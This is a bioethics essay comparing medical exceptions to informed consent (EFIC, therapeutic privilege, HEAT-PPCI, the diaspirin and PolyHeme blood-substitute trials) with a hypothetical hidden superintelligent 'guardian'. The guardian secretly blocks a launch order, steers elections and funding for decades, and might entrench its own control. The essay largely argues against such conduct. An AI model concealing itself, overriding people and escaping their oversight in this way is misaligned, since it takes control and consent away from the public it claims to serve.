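# Acting without informed consent: emergency-research waivers, therapeutic privilege and the case of a hidden AI guardian

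## Informed consent, its exceptions and the hidden guardian

Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of a person who is able to decide and knows what matters to the decision. Doctors normally need it before treating a patient, and researchers before enrolling anyone in a study. The doctrine is fairly young. An ancient text in the Hippocratic tradition advised doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and medicine relied largely on trust in the doctor's judgment until the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, then called the research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the requirement as the core of bioethics.

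Practice is less absolute than the Code. Researchers may enrol unconscious patients in some emergency trials, and doctors may sometimes withhold information when disclosing it would itself cause serious harm. Both exceptions carry conditions that lawyers, doctors and ethicists have debated for decades. Those conditions can help us think about an imagined case that no specific law covers, in which an AI far more capable than people acts for their good and hides its existence. The question is whether the reasons that excuse the researcher and the doctor would also excuse the AI.

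### What consent is made of

Bioethicists commonly divide consent into five parts: disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and authorization.

Disclosure is the doctor's job, and under *Informed Consent* (2024), an ethics opinion of the American Medical Association, it covers the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of the proposed treatment, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. Understanding is what the patient takes in, which may be much less than the doctor explained. Many people who join trials do not grasp that they might get a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made, so a confused patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about brain surgery. Voluntariness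 rules out threats and, on most accounts, subtler pressure, such as a patient's fear of worse care if she turns down her own doctor's study. Authorization is the act of agreeing, whether by signing a form or by holding out an arm for the needle.

The parts of informed consent can fail separately. An unconscious man lacks capacity, so disclosure to him would be pointless. A patient whose doctor hides her prognosis has capacity but lacks the facts.

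One reason to require informed consent is safety. Consent protects people from researchers who care too much about their results and from doctors who are careless or overconfident, and patients usually know their own interests better than a doctor does. But safety cannot be the only reason, because then doctors could override a patient whenever everyone competent agreed that she was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a future version of this problem, in which patients refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had.

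The other answer is control over one's own life. An adult Jehovah's Witness who understands the risks may refuse a blood transfusion, and doctors must respect her refusal even if she dies as a result. Philosophers usually call this control autonomy, but they disagree about what autonomy means. If a patient refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, his choice is hardly autonomous in any demanding sense, yet doctors still may not operate on him by force. One explanation is that control means having the last word on certain matters, whether or not one is well informed. Philosophers have proposed other grounds for consent, including trust in doctors and "non-domination", the idea that no one should live under another's arbitrary power. Non-domination is closely related to control, and it matters a great deal when the other party is vastly stronger.

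### Five ways of acting without consent

The emergency treatment exception is the most familiar. A doctor may begin urgent standard care when the patient cannot take part in the decision, no one who could decide for him is available, and he is not known to refuse. The AMA also requires the doctor to inform the patient or his surrogate as soon as possible and get consent for any continuing treatment. Internal Medicine News (2010) gave a hard example. An unconscious motorcyclist with a ruptured spleen needs surgery and blood, and no next of kin can be found in time. In his wallet is an old card identifying him as a Jehovah's Witness who must never receive blood, with a line drawn across that part. The case for treating him would be easy without the card, but the surgeon now has to judge whether he counts as known to refuse.

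The exception from informed consent (EFIC), a 1996 US rule, covers research. It allows a trial of a new drug for severe head injury, for example, to enrol patients who arrive unconscious. This differs morally from emergency treatment because no one yet knows whether the drug works, and some patients may get a placebo.

The minimal-risk waiver is a separate rule that does not require an emergency. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve and monitor research on people in the United States, may waive consent for a study that adds no more than minimal risk. For example, a hospital might compare two standard drugs when its patients could have received either one anyway. Under the version for drug and device trials, printed in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, the board must also find that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver and that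 the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those trials, added this version only in December 2023, in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent*. It is not always clear how this waiver relates to EFIC. *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) reports on a workshop that discussed emergency trials of treatments already in use. Such a trial may add very little risk, but its patients face a high risk of death from their condition, and it remains unclear how "minimal risk" applies to them.

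A patient may also choose not to be told. A woman awaiting a biopsy result might ask the doctor to give it to her daughter instead. The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) tells doctors to honour such a request if it seems to reflect her genuine wishes. She gives up information but keeps control, because she knows there is something to learn and can change her mind.

Under therapeutic privilege, the doctor makes that choice for the patient. A psychiatrist might put off telling a patient in a suicidal crisis that a scan has shown a tumour. The AMA (2011) defined the practice as withholding pertinent information in the belief that disclosure is "medically contraindicated", and distinguished it from withholding information in emergencies. Therapeutic privilege is the most contested of the five exceptions. In its newer opinion, the AMA calls withholding information without the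 patient's knowledge or consent ethically unacceptable except in an emergency. Therapeutic privilege still survives as a legal defence, but its tests vary by jurisdiction.

### How US emergency research stopped and restarted

American researchers had long enrolled emergency patients under deferred consent, treating them first and asking for agreement to continue once the patient or a representative could answer. *Research Without Consent* (Biros, 2003) describes how regulators stopped accepting this in 1993. In April the FDA shut down a study of a new resuscitation technique that had been enrolling patients for more than a year, citing deferred consent and concerns about the study's design. That same month the University of Nebraska's IRB approved a head-injury trial that relied on deferred consent, and during its review it challenged the federal rules as too restrictive for emergency research.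 The FDA began looking into whether the trial was legal. In August the Office for Protection from Research Risks, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), told institutions to halt studies that lacked advance consent from the patient or a legally authorized representative, someone the law allows to consent for a patient who cannot.

The halt stopped researchers from testing unproven treatments that doctors could still give without consent as emergency care. Much of standard resuscitation care had never gone through an adequate trial, as the FDA acknowledged when it proposed a new rule in 1995. Requiring a relative's consent also skewed study samples. Pilot studies for a trial of cooling after severe head injury had lost many minority patients because their families had no telephone. In July 1995 the HHS Secretary let that trial proceed without consent, provided the researchers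 first consulted the community.

Congress had meanwhile taken an interest, which was hostile at first. In March 1994, a House subcommittee under Ron Wyden released a document called "Human Guinea Pig Research in Emergency Rooms". Emergency physicians met his staff before the hearing, which then focused on inconsistencies in the regulations rather than on individual researchers. The FDA's later proposal drew about 90 comments, 16 of them opposed, and some opponents invoked Nazi Germany and the American radiation experiments on unwitting patients. The FDA replied in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) that people who cannot decide for themselves are entitled to additional protections, and that the rule would supply them. The rule took effect on 1 November 1996, 39 months after the August notice. HHS issued a matching waiver for research outside the FDA's authority.

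An IRB may approve a trial under the rule only with the concurrence of a licensed physician who has no other part in the study. Shortened from the text in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the conditions are:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and valid scientific evidence is necessary to find out what is safe and effective.
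2. Consent is not feasible: the patients' condition prevents it, treatment must start before a representative could give it, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
3. Taking part offers the prospect of direct benefit to the patients, with support from animal and other preclinical studies, and the risks are reasonable.
4. The trial could not practicably go ahead without the exception.
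5. The researchers define the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment can still work, and commit to trying to reach a representative within it.
6. The IRB has approved a consent procedure for every case where consent turns out to be feasible, and a procedure for relatives to object.
7. There are additional protections, including community consultation, public disclosure before and after the trial, an independent data monitoring committee, and an attempt to ask a relative about objections when no representative is available.
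8. The patient, or failing that a representative or relative, learns of the enrolment at the earliest feasible opportunity and may end it at any time without penalty.

### The hidden guardian

A hidden guardian is an imagined AI, far more capable than people and well disposed to them, that acts on their behalf and conceals its existence. The clearest published version is the "protector god" in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by Max Tegmark that sets out twelve possible futures with advanced AI. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, describes it as a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that maximizes human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark's list also includes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everyone knows runs society and that most people regard as a good thing. Benevolent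 power therefore does not have to be secret, so the secrecy needs its own justification. The protector god also preserves the *feeling* of control, which people can have even when they are not in control.

Philosophers have also asked how a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human intelligence, might reveal itself, and have compared it with the God of the Bible, who chooses when to appear and to whom. Such an AI might stay hidden for its own sake until its energy supply was secure. It need not be friendly, so it resembles the guardian only loosely at most. The strongest case for the guardian requires that it hide for people's good, because they would be worse off knowing about it, perhaps through panic or a struggle among governments to capture it.

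No law covers such a guardian, and no one wrote the medical rules with one in mind, so the comparison is only a moral analogy. It quickly becomes misleading unless we separate what the guardian does to people, such as blocking a launch order or tilting an election, from its concealment of its own existence. EFIC is relevant to the guardian's actions because it lets researchers act on people who have not consented, though it requires publicity. Therapeutic privilege is relevant to the concealment because it lets a doctor withhold a fact from a patient, but that patient knows she has a doctor. US law also has a case in which consent can be waived but disclosure is still required. According to eCFR, the President may waive consent for giving troops an experimental drug in a particular military operation, but each service member must first receive a written information sheet about the drug.

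Much also depends on how long the guardian acts, as two test cases illustrate. In the *single rescue*, it stops one imminent catastrophe that leaves no time to ask anyone. Suppose a faulty warning system reports a nuclear attack, a government is minutes from firing back, and the guardian secretly blocks the order. The guardian is at its most sympathetic here, and its position is much like that of a surgeon with an unconscious patient. In *standing guidance*, the guardian steers public decisions for decades by shaping which research gets money, which candidates do well and which treaties hold. Suppose it steers well, and people end up healthier and more peaceful than they would have been without it. The benefits may be far larger than those of any one rescue, but the guardian also had decades in which it could have asked for consent.

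Each medical condition can then receive one of three verdicts in each test case: met as written, met in purpose only, or not met. The second verdict is needed because a literal reading would fail the guardian on technicalities. For example, the 1996 rule calls for animal studies, but no animal study could test a plan for blocking a launch order. That condition exists for safety, so a guardian might meet its purpose if it had already gathered strong evidence that its plan would help the people affected. A guardian relying only on its own confidence would not meet the condition. Other conditions, such as a relative's chance to object, exist mainly to give people control, and a guardian cannot make up for failing them just by being good at its job.

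## Inability to consent

The 1996 rule waives consent only when researchers could not have asked for it. Paragraph (a)(2) requires three obstacles, which concern the patients, their representatives and the chance of identifying likely patients in advance. The eCFR text is fairly exact about the first, requiring that patients be unable to consent "as a result of their medical condition" and not for some other reason.

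The exception applies only if researchers cannot identify the patients beforehand. Researchers testing a drug for cardiac arrest in the street cannot do this, because nobody knows who will collapse. But if the trial concerned cardiac arrest during one kind of planned heart operation, every future patient would be on a surgical list, and the researchers could ask each of them for consent the week before, while they were awake and had time to decide. The exception would then not apply, even though the patients would be just as unconscious when the treatment started.

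Paragraph (a)(4) adds the condition that the trial "could not practicably be carried out without the waiver". The rule does not define "practicably", and researchers seem to find the test hard to explain. *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research* (Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan, 2025) cites a 2018 review which found that investigators often struggled to explain in their published reports why their study merited the exception.

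The duty in paragraph (a)(5) to try to reach a representative within the therapeutic window applies to each patient separately. If the researcher reaches one in time, he must ask for consent "rather than proceeding without" it, and he must later summarise his efforts for the IRB. Suppose a head-injury drug can still work four hours after the accident, and a patient arrives unconscious after forty minutes. The researcher has at most three hours and twenty minutes to find the man's wife, and if she answers the phone after ten minutes, he must ask her for consent. Searching can delay a drug that works better the sooner it is given, and the rule sets no minimum time for the search. But a researcher who makes no attempt to reach a representative has broken his commitment, even if the patient was deeply unconscious.

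### HEAT-PPCI

The 2014 British trial HEAT-PPCI shows how far researchers can extend the idea that patients cannot consent. It compared two anti-clotting drugs in routine use, heparin and bivalirudin, in people having an emergency procedure to reopen a blocked artery after a heart attack. The doctors assigned one drug at random, treated the patient and asked for consent afterwards. According to Relias Media's *Informed consent and STEMI research participants controversy*, they did not mention the trial beforehand, although almost all earlier studies of this type of heart attack had asked patients first. The trial included 97% of eligible patients, Healio (2014) reported.

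The investigators wanted that figure to be high. They noted in the trial report, as quoted by Sahan and colleagues, that researchers often fail to approach very sick, elderly or frail patients, poorer people, women and members of ethnic minorities. They therefore adopted a policy they called "Every Patient, Every Time". When they presented the results to the American College of Cardiology, one panellist hoped that medicine had not returned to an era of "experimenting on humans without their consent". Another said he would hold the leaders of their organisation accountable for ensuring the public knew what was going on.

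Adeel Shahzad, who presented the findings, replied that the patients were in pain and possibly under the influence of drugs. The average time from arrival to reopening the artery was 29 minutes, and he did not believe informed consent was possible in those conditions. According to The Hospitalist, the investigators also stressed that three national oversight bodies had approved the design. David Shaw, an ethicist at the University of Basel, argued that delayed consent was better than asking at once, according to Cardiovascular News' *Use of delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI was "entirely ethical"*. He also pointed out, in an editorial that NEJM (2014) quoted, that in ordinary care a doctor would choose between the two drugs without involving the patient.

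Only some of these reasons concern inability to consent. Pain, sedation and a 29-minute deadline suggest that a patient could not give proper consent. Shaw's point about ordinary care suggests that little was at stake. It would apply equally to a patient sitting comfortably with an hour to spare, so it belongs with the minimal-risk waiver. The wish for a representative sample is also separate from inability. If researchers tend to pass over women and frail people, they could start approaching them. Asking for consent would still bias the sample somewhat, since people who decline may differ from people who agree, but it would not prevent the trial from being carried out.

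The US rule did not bind HEAT-PPCI, which had what Sahan and colleagues describe as the British equivalent of EFIC approval. Had the rule applied, I think the trial would have met some of its conditions and failed others. Nobody could have known beforehand who would have a heart attack, and relatives would often have been out of reach for those 29 minutes. It is less clear whether the patients' condition left them unable to consent, because some people having a heart attack are barely conscious while others can hold a conversation. It is also harder to show that asking for consent was impracticable when earlier trials had managed to do it. Relias Media mentions two quick ways to get consent, a short form that covers only the essentials and a decision by a health proxy. The trial could not have met the duty to try to get consent, because its policy was to ask nobody beforehand.

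The trial's results were useful, but they do not show that the patients were unable to take part in the decision. Heparin did better than bivalirudin and, according to an editorial quoted in NEJM Journal Watch (2014), cost less than a 400th as much. However, the American College of Cardiology's *How Effective Are Antithrombotic Therapies in Primary PCI* (2014) notes that the trial ran at a single centre and that doctors knew which drug each patient received.

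HEAT-PPCI therefore shows a difference between people whom no one can ask for consent and people whom it is inconvenient to ask. One way to tell them apart is to look at who bears the burden of asking. If asking would delay treatment while a patient's heart muscle dies, it harms the patient, and it is reasonable to count him among those who cannot be asked. If asking would mean hiring another nurse, recruiting for an extra year or accepting more refusals, the burden falls on the researchers, or on future patients who must wait for the result. Those burdens matter, but they do not make the patient unable to consent.

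### Patients who can partly decide

Emergency researchers have most experience with conditions such as cardiac arrest, in which no patient can consent. Stroke patients vary more in their ability to consent. Of a hundred patients eligible for a stroke trial, seventy might be unable to follow a question, twenty might understand a sentence or two, and ten might manage a proper discussion. A trial that enrolled only those ten would take ten times as long, and its results might hold only for mild strokes. The trial as a whole is therefore not practicable without the exception, even though some of its patients can consent.

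*Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent*, which came out of a US National Institutes of Health workshop, recommends considering both the individual patient and the whole group of patients. It opposes any fixed cut-off for how many must be unable to consent before a trial qualifies. It also favours giving people a chance to decline when they can take some part in the decision but cannot give full consent. In the stroke example, the researchers would seek consent from the ten, and tell the twenty in one sentence that there is a study and that they can say no.

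Sahan and colleagues use the same idea to argue more generally that although a board approves the exception for a whole study, a clinician may legitimately use it only patient by patient. They think the HEAT-PPCI investigators treated their approval as blanket permission and so risked using patients merely as a means to the trial's ends. The text of the US rule supports them, because it requires an attempt to reach a representative for each subject and a consent procedure ready for anyone who turns out to be able to use it.

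But Sahan and colleagues also want clinicians to have wider discretion, which they illustrate with an imaginary doctor called Ken. Ken's trial compares a new treatment for head injury with an unsatisfactory standard one, and anyone aged 18 to 80 is eligible. Two unconscious patients arrive, a frail woman of 75 and a man of 19 with physical signs of a developmental disorder. No one knows their wishes and no relatives are at hand. Ken may enrol both, but he worries about how the woman will cope with the new treatment, and he is reluctant to put someone so young into an experiment without talking to him or his parents. They think Ken can reasonably leave both patients out.

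I think this is the weaker part of their case. Ken could not have asked either patient or anyone who knew them, so leaving them out of the trial gives them no more say than enrolling them would have. He hesitates mostly out of concern for their welfare, but he has little evidence to go on, since the trial exists because no one knows which treatment is better. He suspects he may simply be comfortable with the treatment he knows. The patients he is leaving out are a frail older woman and a disabled man. If many doctors did the same, the trial would teach us little about patients like these, and their doctors would have to go on guessing. The HEAT-PPCI investigators were worried about exactly this.

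Sahan and colleagues recognise the problem. They say clinicians should think carefully and give good reasons for leaving someone out, particularly someone from a group that trials often exclude, but admit that specifying which reasons are good will not be simple. They also concede that their approach might not change who ends up in a trial, because they are more concerned with how doctors treat patients at enrolment. One can accept that each patient needs a separate check on whether anyone could be asked for consent without accepting that a doctor's unease is enough to exclude her. The separate check is what matters for the guardian, because it means that a single finding that "humanity cannot consent" cannot justify everything the guardian does.

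### Are people incapacitated next to a superintelligence?

The guardian's best argument starts from a doctor who treats a delirious man without his agreement because she can follow the decision and he cannot. The gap in understanding between a superintelligence and an ordinary adult may be far wider than the gap between that doctor and her patient. Ordinary adults could not check the guardian's forecasts or even list the options it is choosing between, and groups of healthy people have made catastrophic decisions. If the doctor may act because she can see what would serve her patient and he cannot, then the guardian may act for all of us. It could do so without despising anyone, treating people as a good doctor treats a confused patient, gently and with attention to what he cares about.

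The argument works only if capacity is comparative, so that my right to decide depends on how my abilities compare with those of whoever wants to decide for me. The law treats capacity as a threshold. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if he cannot make that decision at the time because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. He is unable to decide if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. How well anyone else would decide is irrelevant to this test. A cardiologist understands a carpenter's heart much better than the carpenter does, but the decision belongs to the carpenter if he can do those four things.

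A healthy adult has no impairment of the kind the Act describes, and being less intelligent than a superintelligence is not a disorder. The Act also sets a modest standard for understanding, which matters if the guardian's advocate dismisses the impairment requirement as a technicality and argues that the real test is whether people can understand the decision. A person meets that standard if he can follow an explanation suited to his circumstances, in simple language or with visual aids. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing, but patients agree to anaesthesia every day without knowing how anaesthetics work.

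To meet that standard, the guardian would have to explain roughly what its plan would do and what would probably happen without it, but not the reasoning behind the plan. An AI far more capable than people should also be far better at explaining things to them, which makes it harder to claim that no explanation would work. Other principles in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* support the same conclusion. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

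I don't think we can rule out choices whose consequences no human could grasp, however they were explained. But people could still decide whether to hand such choices over, much as a patient tells a surgeon before an operation to use her judgment if she finds something unexpected. Ordinary adults can understand the question "Do you want an AI to handle matters that you cannot understand?"

Some philosophers reject the competence threshold, which gives the guardian's advocate another argument. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, argues that in practice we weigh together the harm a decision would do to the person, its importance in terms of her own values, how far overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and her abilities. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, hold that doctors may sometimes overrule a competent patient's refusal, and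 that incompetence alone does not justify overruling anyone. If they are right, there could be a case for the guardian overruling even fully competent people.

It would be a limited case, though. Den Hartogh weighs people's values and autonomy along with the harm, and many people care a great deal about having a say in how their society runs. Both works are also about whether to respect a decision that a patient has made or is about to make, but the hidden guardian never gives people the chance to make a decision about it.

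A subtler version of the argument raises the threshold for competence as decisions become riskier. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, thinks that people earn a right against interference by showing that they can acquire knowledge, reason about means to their ends, and form and revise a plan of life. How well they must do these things depends on how risky the decision is. A guardian might therefore say that decisions about nuclear weapons or the far future are so risky that no human meets the threshold. I find this the most troubling form of the argument, because there is no obvious point at which the threshold should stop rising. But it would also disqualify every parliament and every electorate from the decisions that matter most to them, whether or not anyone better was available. Roberts meant his account to protect people from paternalism, which it cannot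 do if no one can meet the threshold.

### Wikler's problem

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this difficulty in 1979, long before anyone applied it to AI. His paper "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded", whose title uses the standard term of its day for people with a mild intellectual disability, asks whether greater intelligence gives someone the right to overrule others. If most adults may restrict such people's choices for their own good, then it seems that much cleverer people could do the same to most adults. Anyone who accepts the first kind of restriction but rejects the second has to explain the difference.

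On a threshold view of competence, most adults have enough ability to run their own lives, and having more does not give anyone extra authority. Wikler's later work shows why this protection may not last. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes him on people with a mild or moderate intellectual disability who manage well on certain farms but not in the city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself and so made its less able neighbours incompetent. Wikler then imagines a society in which some people have artificially enhanced intelligence, and asks whether they would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent. He answers, "In a word: yes." Hanson calls this a great test case for paternalists, who would have to accept the same treatment from minds superior to their own.

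*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues against Wikler that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do this to people of normal ability. That is a plausible reading of liberalism, but it does not remove the problem of the city. If life became too complicated for people of normal ability to cope with, they might fall below the threshold of competence even though they had not changed.

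A hidden guardian may itself cause people's inability to consent. People arranged the world we live in today, and most adults can understand the choices they face when someone explains them. A guardian that steered society for decades could change that, even unintentionally, by favouring institutions so intricate that only a superintelligence could manage them. It might then cite everyone's confusion as a reason to stay in charge. The 1996 rule requires the inability to consent to come from the patients' medical condition, so it would not help a researcher who sedated patients in the ambulance and then reported that they were unable to consent. Even a guardian that never complicates anything causes a similar inability by hiding, because nobody can agree to the guidance of an AI they have never heard of.

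### The two test cases

These are the verdicts I would give on the conditions in paragraphs (a)(2), (a)(4) and (a)(5).

| Condition | Single rescue | Standing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People's own condition prevents consent | Met in purpose only | Not met |
| Action must start before a representative could consent | Met in purpose only | Not met |
| No reasonable way to identify those affected beforehand | Met in purpose only if the guardian or the danger is new; otherwise not met | Not met |
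| Not practicable without the exception | Met in purpose only | Not met |
| An attempt to reach a representative in time | Not met, unless the guardian first tries to warn the government | Not met |

In the single rescue, a government is minutes away from retaliating for a nuclear attack that never happened. The people in danger are healthy adults, many of them asleep, who have the capacity to consent but not the time, so the guardian fails the first condition as written. But the condition exists so that researchers ask anyone who is able to answer, and no one could ask millions of people and collect their replies in four minutes. No one is a legally authorized representative for a whole population either, and a parliament could not meet in time. Because the shortage of time is real and delay would harm the people the guardian is trying to save, they belong with the patients who cannot be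 asked.

The guardian's own history is more of a problem. False alarms are a foreseeable danger and everyone on Earth is a likely victim, so a guardian that had existed for ten years could have asked long ago whether people would want it to block a mistaken launch. The researchers whose future patients are all on a surgical list could likewise have asked in advance. Only a guardian that came into being shortly before the crisis, or that faced a danger it could not have foreseen, had no earlier opportunity to ask.

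The guardian also has to try to reach someone during the crisis itself. The obvious person is the leader who is about to give the order. He is awake and competent, but he believes a warning that the guardian knows is false. Telling him so, with the evidence attached, might take seconds. He might not believe the message, and the guardian could be ready to block the order if he didn't. But a guardian that blocks the order without first trying to contact him has not met this requirement.

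Stopping the launch can also be defended without the medical exception. The order would kill people in another country, and nobody needs a man's consent to knock a gun out of his hand when he is pointing it at someone else. This may well be the better justification, but it does not show that the leader or the public is incapacitated, and it would cover very little of what a guardian does when it decides which research gets money.

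In standing guidance, the guardian has decades to explain itself, answer questions, let people argue, and ask again ten years later. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to consider whether and when that person is likely to regain it. They must also, so far as reasonably practicable, help the person take part in the decision and improve their ability to do so. So even if people did lack capacity compared with a superintelligence, a guardian with thirty years would have to spend some of that time helping them understand the choices it was making.

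The need to stay hidden does not excuse a guardian from asking for consent, because the same excuse would cover every secret scheme, including fraud. The test is whether asking would make it impracticable to do the good that the guardian intends, and people could also become healthier and more peaceful with the help of an AI they knew about. Whether knowing about it would seriously harm them is a separate question, which the need for secrecy does not settle.

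Some of the decisions made over those decades would be real emergencies, and the guardian could argue for each one separately, as a doctor must for each patient. But the argument gets weaker each time. After the first blocked launch, the guardian knows that such emergencies happen and has perhaps several years to ask for consent before the next one. If it still hasn't asked anyone by then, it can't use the second emergency as an excuse.

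## Expected benefit and independent review

Even when a researcher cannot ask a patient for consent, the 1996 rule requires good grounds for thinking that the treatment could help her, and the researcher cannot decide alone whether those grounds are good enough. The guardian has good intentions, but because it hides, nobody else can review its decisions.

### What the rule counts as benefit

In guidance issued in 2011 and updated in 2013, the FDA explained what "unproven or unsatisfactory" means in paragraph (a)(1). A treatment is unproven if there is no substantial evidence that it works for the condition, even if it is the standard of care. An effective treatment can still be unsatisfactory, for instance because too many patients die anyway, because it takes too long to stop a seizure, or because it needs refrigeration but has to be used in the field.

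Paragraph (a)(3) covers direct benefit and reasonable risk. The eCFR text requires the IRB to weigh the risks against what researchers know about the condition, the standard therapy and the new treatment. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how serious the patients' condition is. A drug that causes a stroke in 2% of patients would be a terrible treatment for a broken wrist, but it might be worth trying for a condition that would otherwise kill 60% of them.

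The FDA expects researchers to run the earliest human studies of a drug on volunteers who can consent, because those studies generally offer participants no prospect of benefit. A later trial may aim to improve an outcome other than survival, such as disability after a stroke, if the harm is severe and closely associated with death. It may also be too small to prove that the treatment works, since each patient could still benefit from taking part. But a trial does not meet the condition if its participants have nothing to gain, however much it might help future patients.

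The evidence must be promising but not conclusive. If doctors already knew that a new drug saved lives, it would be wrong to give half the patients a placebo. Ethicists use "equipoise" to mean real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. An investigator may feel sure that his own drug works, but equipoise remains while other experts have good reason to doubt it. According to the FDA, in nearly all placebo trials under the rule, every patient gets standard care plus either the new drug or the placebo. A patient assigned to the placebo therefore gets the care she would have got anyway, and before the assignment she had a chance of getting something better.

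### Who judges

The FDA also judges whether a trial meets these conditions, in addition to the IRB and its uninvolved physician. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, must file a separate application with the FDA stating that the trial may include people who cannot consent, even if the FDA has already allowed other studies of the same drug. The trial cannot start until the FDA authorises it in writing, and the FDA can halt it later if the researchers no longer meet the conditions. An independent data monitoring committee watches the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

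A board that rejects a trial must send its reasons to the investigator and the sponsor. The sponsor must pass them to the FDA, its other investigators and any other board considering the same trial or one much like it. Without this duty, a sponsor could take the trial to another board without disclosing the rejection.

The people on these bodies usually know less about the treatment than the investigator, who may have spent ten years developing it, but they are useful partly because they did not develop it themselves.

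### The diaspirin trial

People who lose a lot of blood can go into shock, where their organs don't get enough oxygen. Doctors can replace the lost volume with saline, but saline carries no oxygen. Baxter Healthcare hoped to improve on saline with diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin, a solution of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, chemically altered to hold together outside red blood cells. The FDA approved a trial on 21 November 1996, twenty days after the rule took effect. It was the first trial under the rule, according to *Monitoring a clinical trial conducted under the Food and Drug Administration regulations* (Lewis, Berry and colleagues, 2001).

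Animal studies had been encouraging. *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin resuscitation improves cerebral perfusion after head injury and shock* (1996), published the same month, reported that the product improved blood flow to the brain in six injured pigs, compared with five given a standard salt solution. Earlier experiments had shown that it raised blood pressure and reduced the area of damage in laboratory models of stroke.

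Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues (1999) reported the results in *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock*. Seventeen US trauma centres enrolled 112 patients between February 1997 and January 1998, using the consent exception when necessary. The researchers randomly assigned patients to receive half a litre of the product or of saline, and the most critically ill could receive up to half a litre more. Ninety-eight patients received an infusion. Within 28 days, 24 of the 52 given the product had died (46%), compared with 8 of the 46 given saline (17%). If the product had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about three times in a thousand.

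The sponsor had planned to enrol 850 patients. Before the first scheduled analysis, a review of the deaths showed an imbalance between the two groups, and 24 days later the monitoring committee recommended suspending enrolment. Further data confirmed the excess deaths, and the trial ended for good. If the death rates had stayed the same, a full trial would have led to roughly 120 additional deaths.

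Lewis and colleagues concluded that the monitoring had worked well, although nobody had found out why the patients died. Some suspected that the product may have raised blood pressure in a way that reduced blood flow to vital organs, so the same effect that had looked promising in the laboratory might have contributed to the deaths. Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues checked this against data from the US trial and a European one in *Diaspirin Cross-Linked Hemoglobin Infusion Did Not Influence Base Deficit*. They found no sign of reduced blood flow in two blood measurements that poor circulation should have made worse.

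The researchers had animal evidence, the FDA's approval and apparently a sincere belief that they might save lives, but they were wrong. The committee that stopped them could tell this from the number of deaths in each group, without a better theory of hemoglobin.

### PolyHeme

Northfield Laboratories made the blood substitute PolyHeme from expired human blood. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* by Moore, Moore and colleagues (2009) describes its large US trial, which enrolled 714 injured patients with very low blood pressure at 29 urban trauma centres. At the scene of the injury, patients received either PolyHeme or a salt solution. In hospital, the control group received blood, while the other group stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units over the first twelve hours after injury, before receiving any blood.

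The hospital stage caused a dispute. Senator Charles Grassley (2006) sent the FDA an open letter by Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, who had been studying the ethics of trials without consent. They supported such trials in general and accepted the ambulance stage of this one, because ambulances carried no blood and saline cannot correct this kind of shock. They also agreed that no one knew whether PolyHeme or blood gave patients a better chance, so by their account there was equipoise. But they objected that blood was the standard treatment and had a good, if imperfect, record. Once a patient was in a hospital that had blood, they argued, doctors needed actual consent to withhold it. The researchers tried to get consent at that point, but if they failed, the patient stayed in the trial by default.

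Kipnis and his colleagues also asked who the twelve hours were meant to benefit. They expected evacuation in these cities to take far less time, and the median journey to hospital turned out to be 26 minutes. A twelve-hour delay is more typical for wounded soldiers who cannot be evacuated. If the design was meant to help soldiers, civilians would bear any additional risk in the hospital stage without benefit to themselves or to people injured later in their communities. According to the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, patients on PolyHeme waited an average of 14.1 hours for a blood transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours in the control group.

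Mark Cichon, a co-investigator, told American Medical News (2004) that consent might be impossible even where blood was available, because of the patient's mental state. Even if that is true, a patient who cannot consent should get a satisfactory treatment when one is available. Northfield's better argument, reported in Medical Device Daily, was that blood "may not be the optimal treatment" early on. Doctors suspected that transfusions contributed to organ failure, although badly injured patients need more blood and are more likely to suffer organ failure for other reasons.

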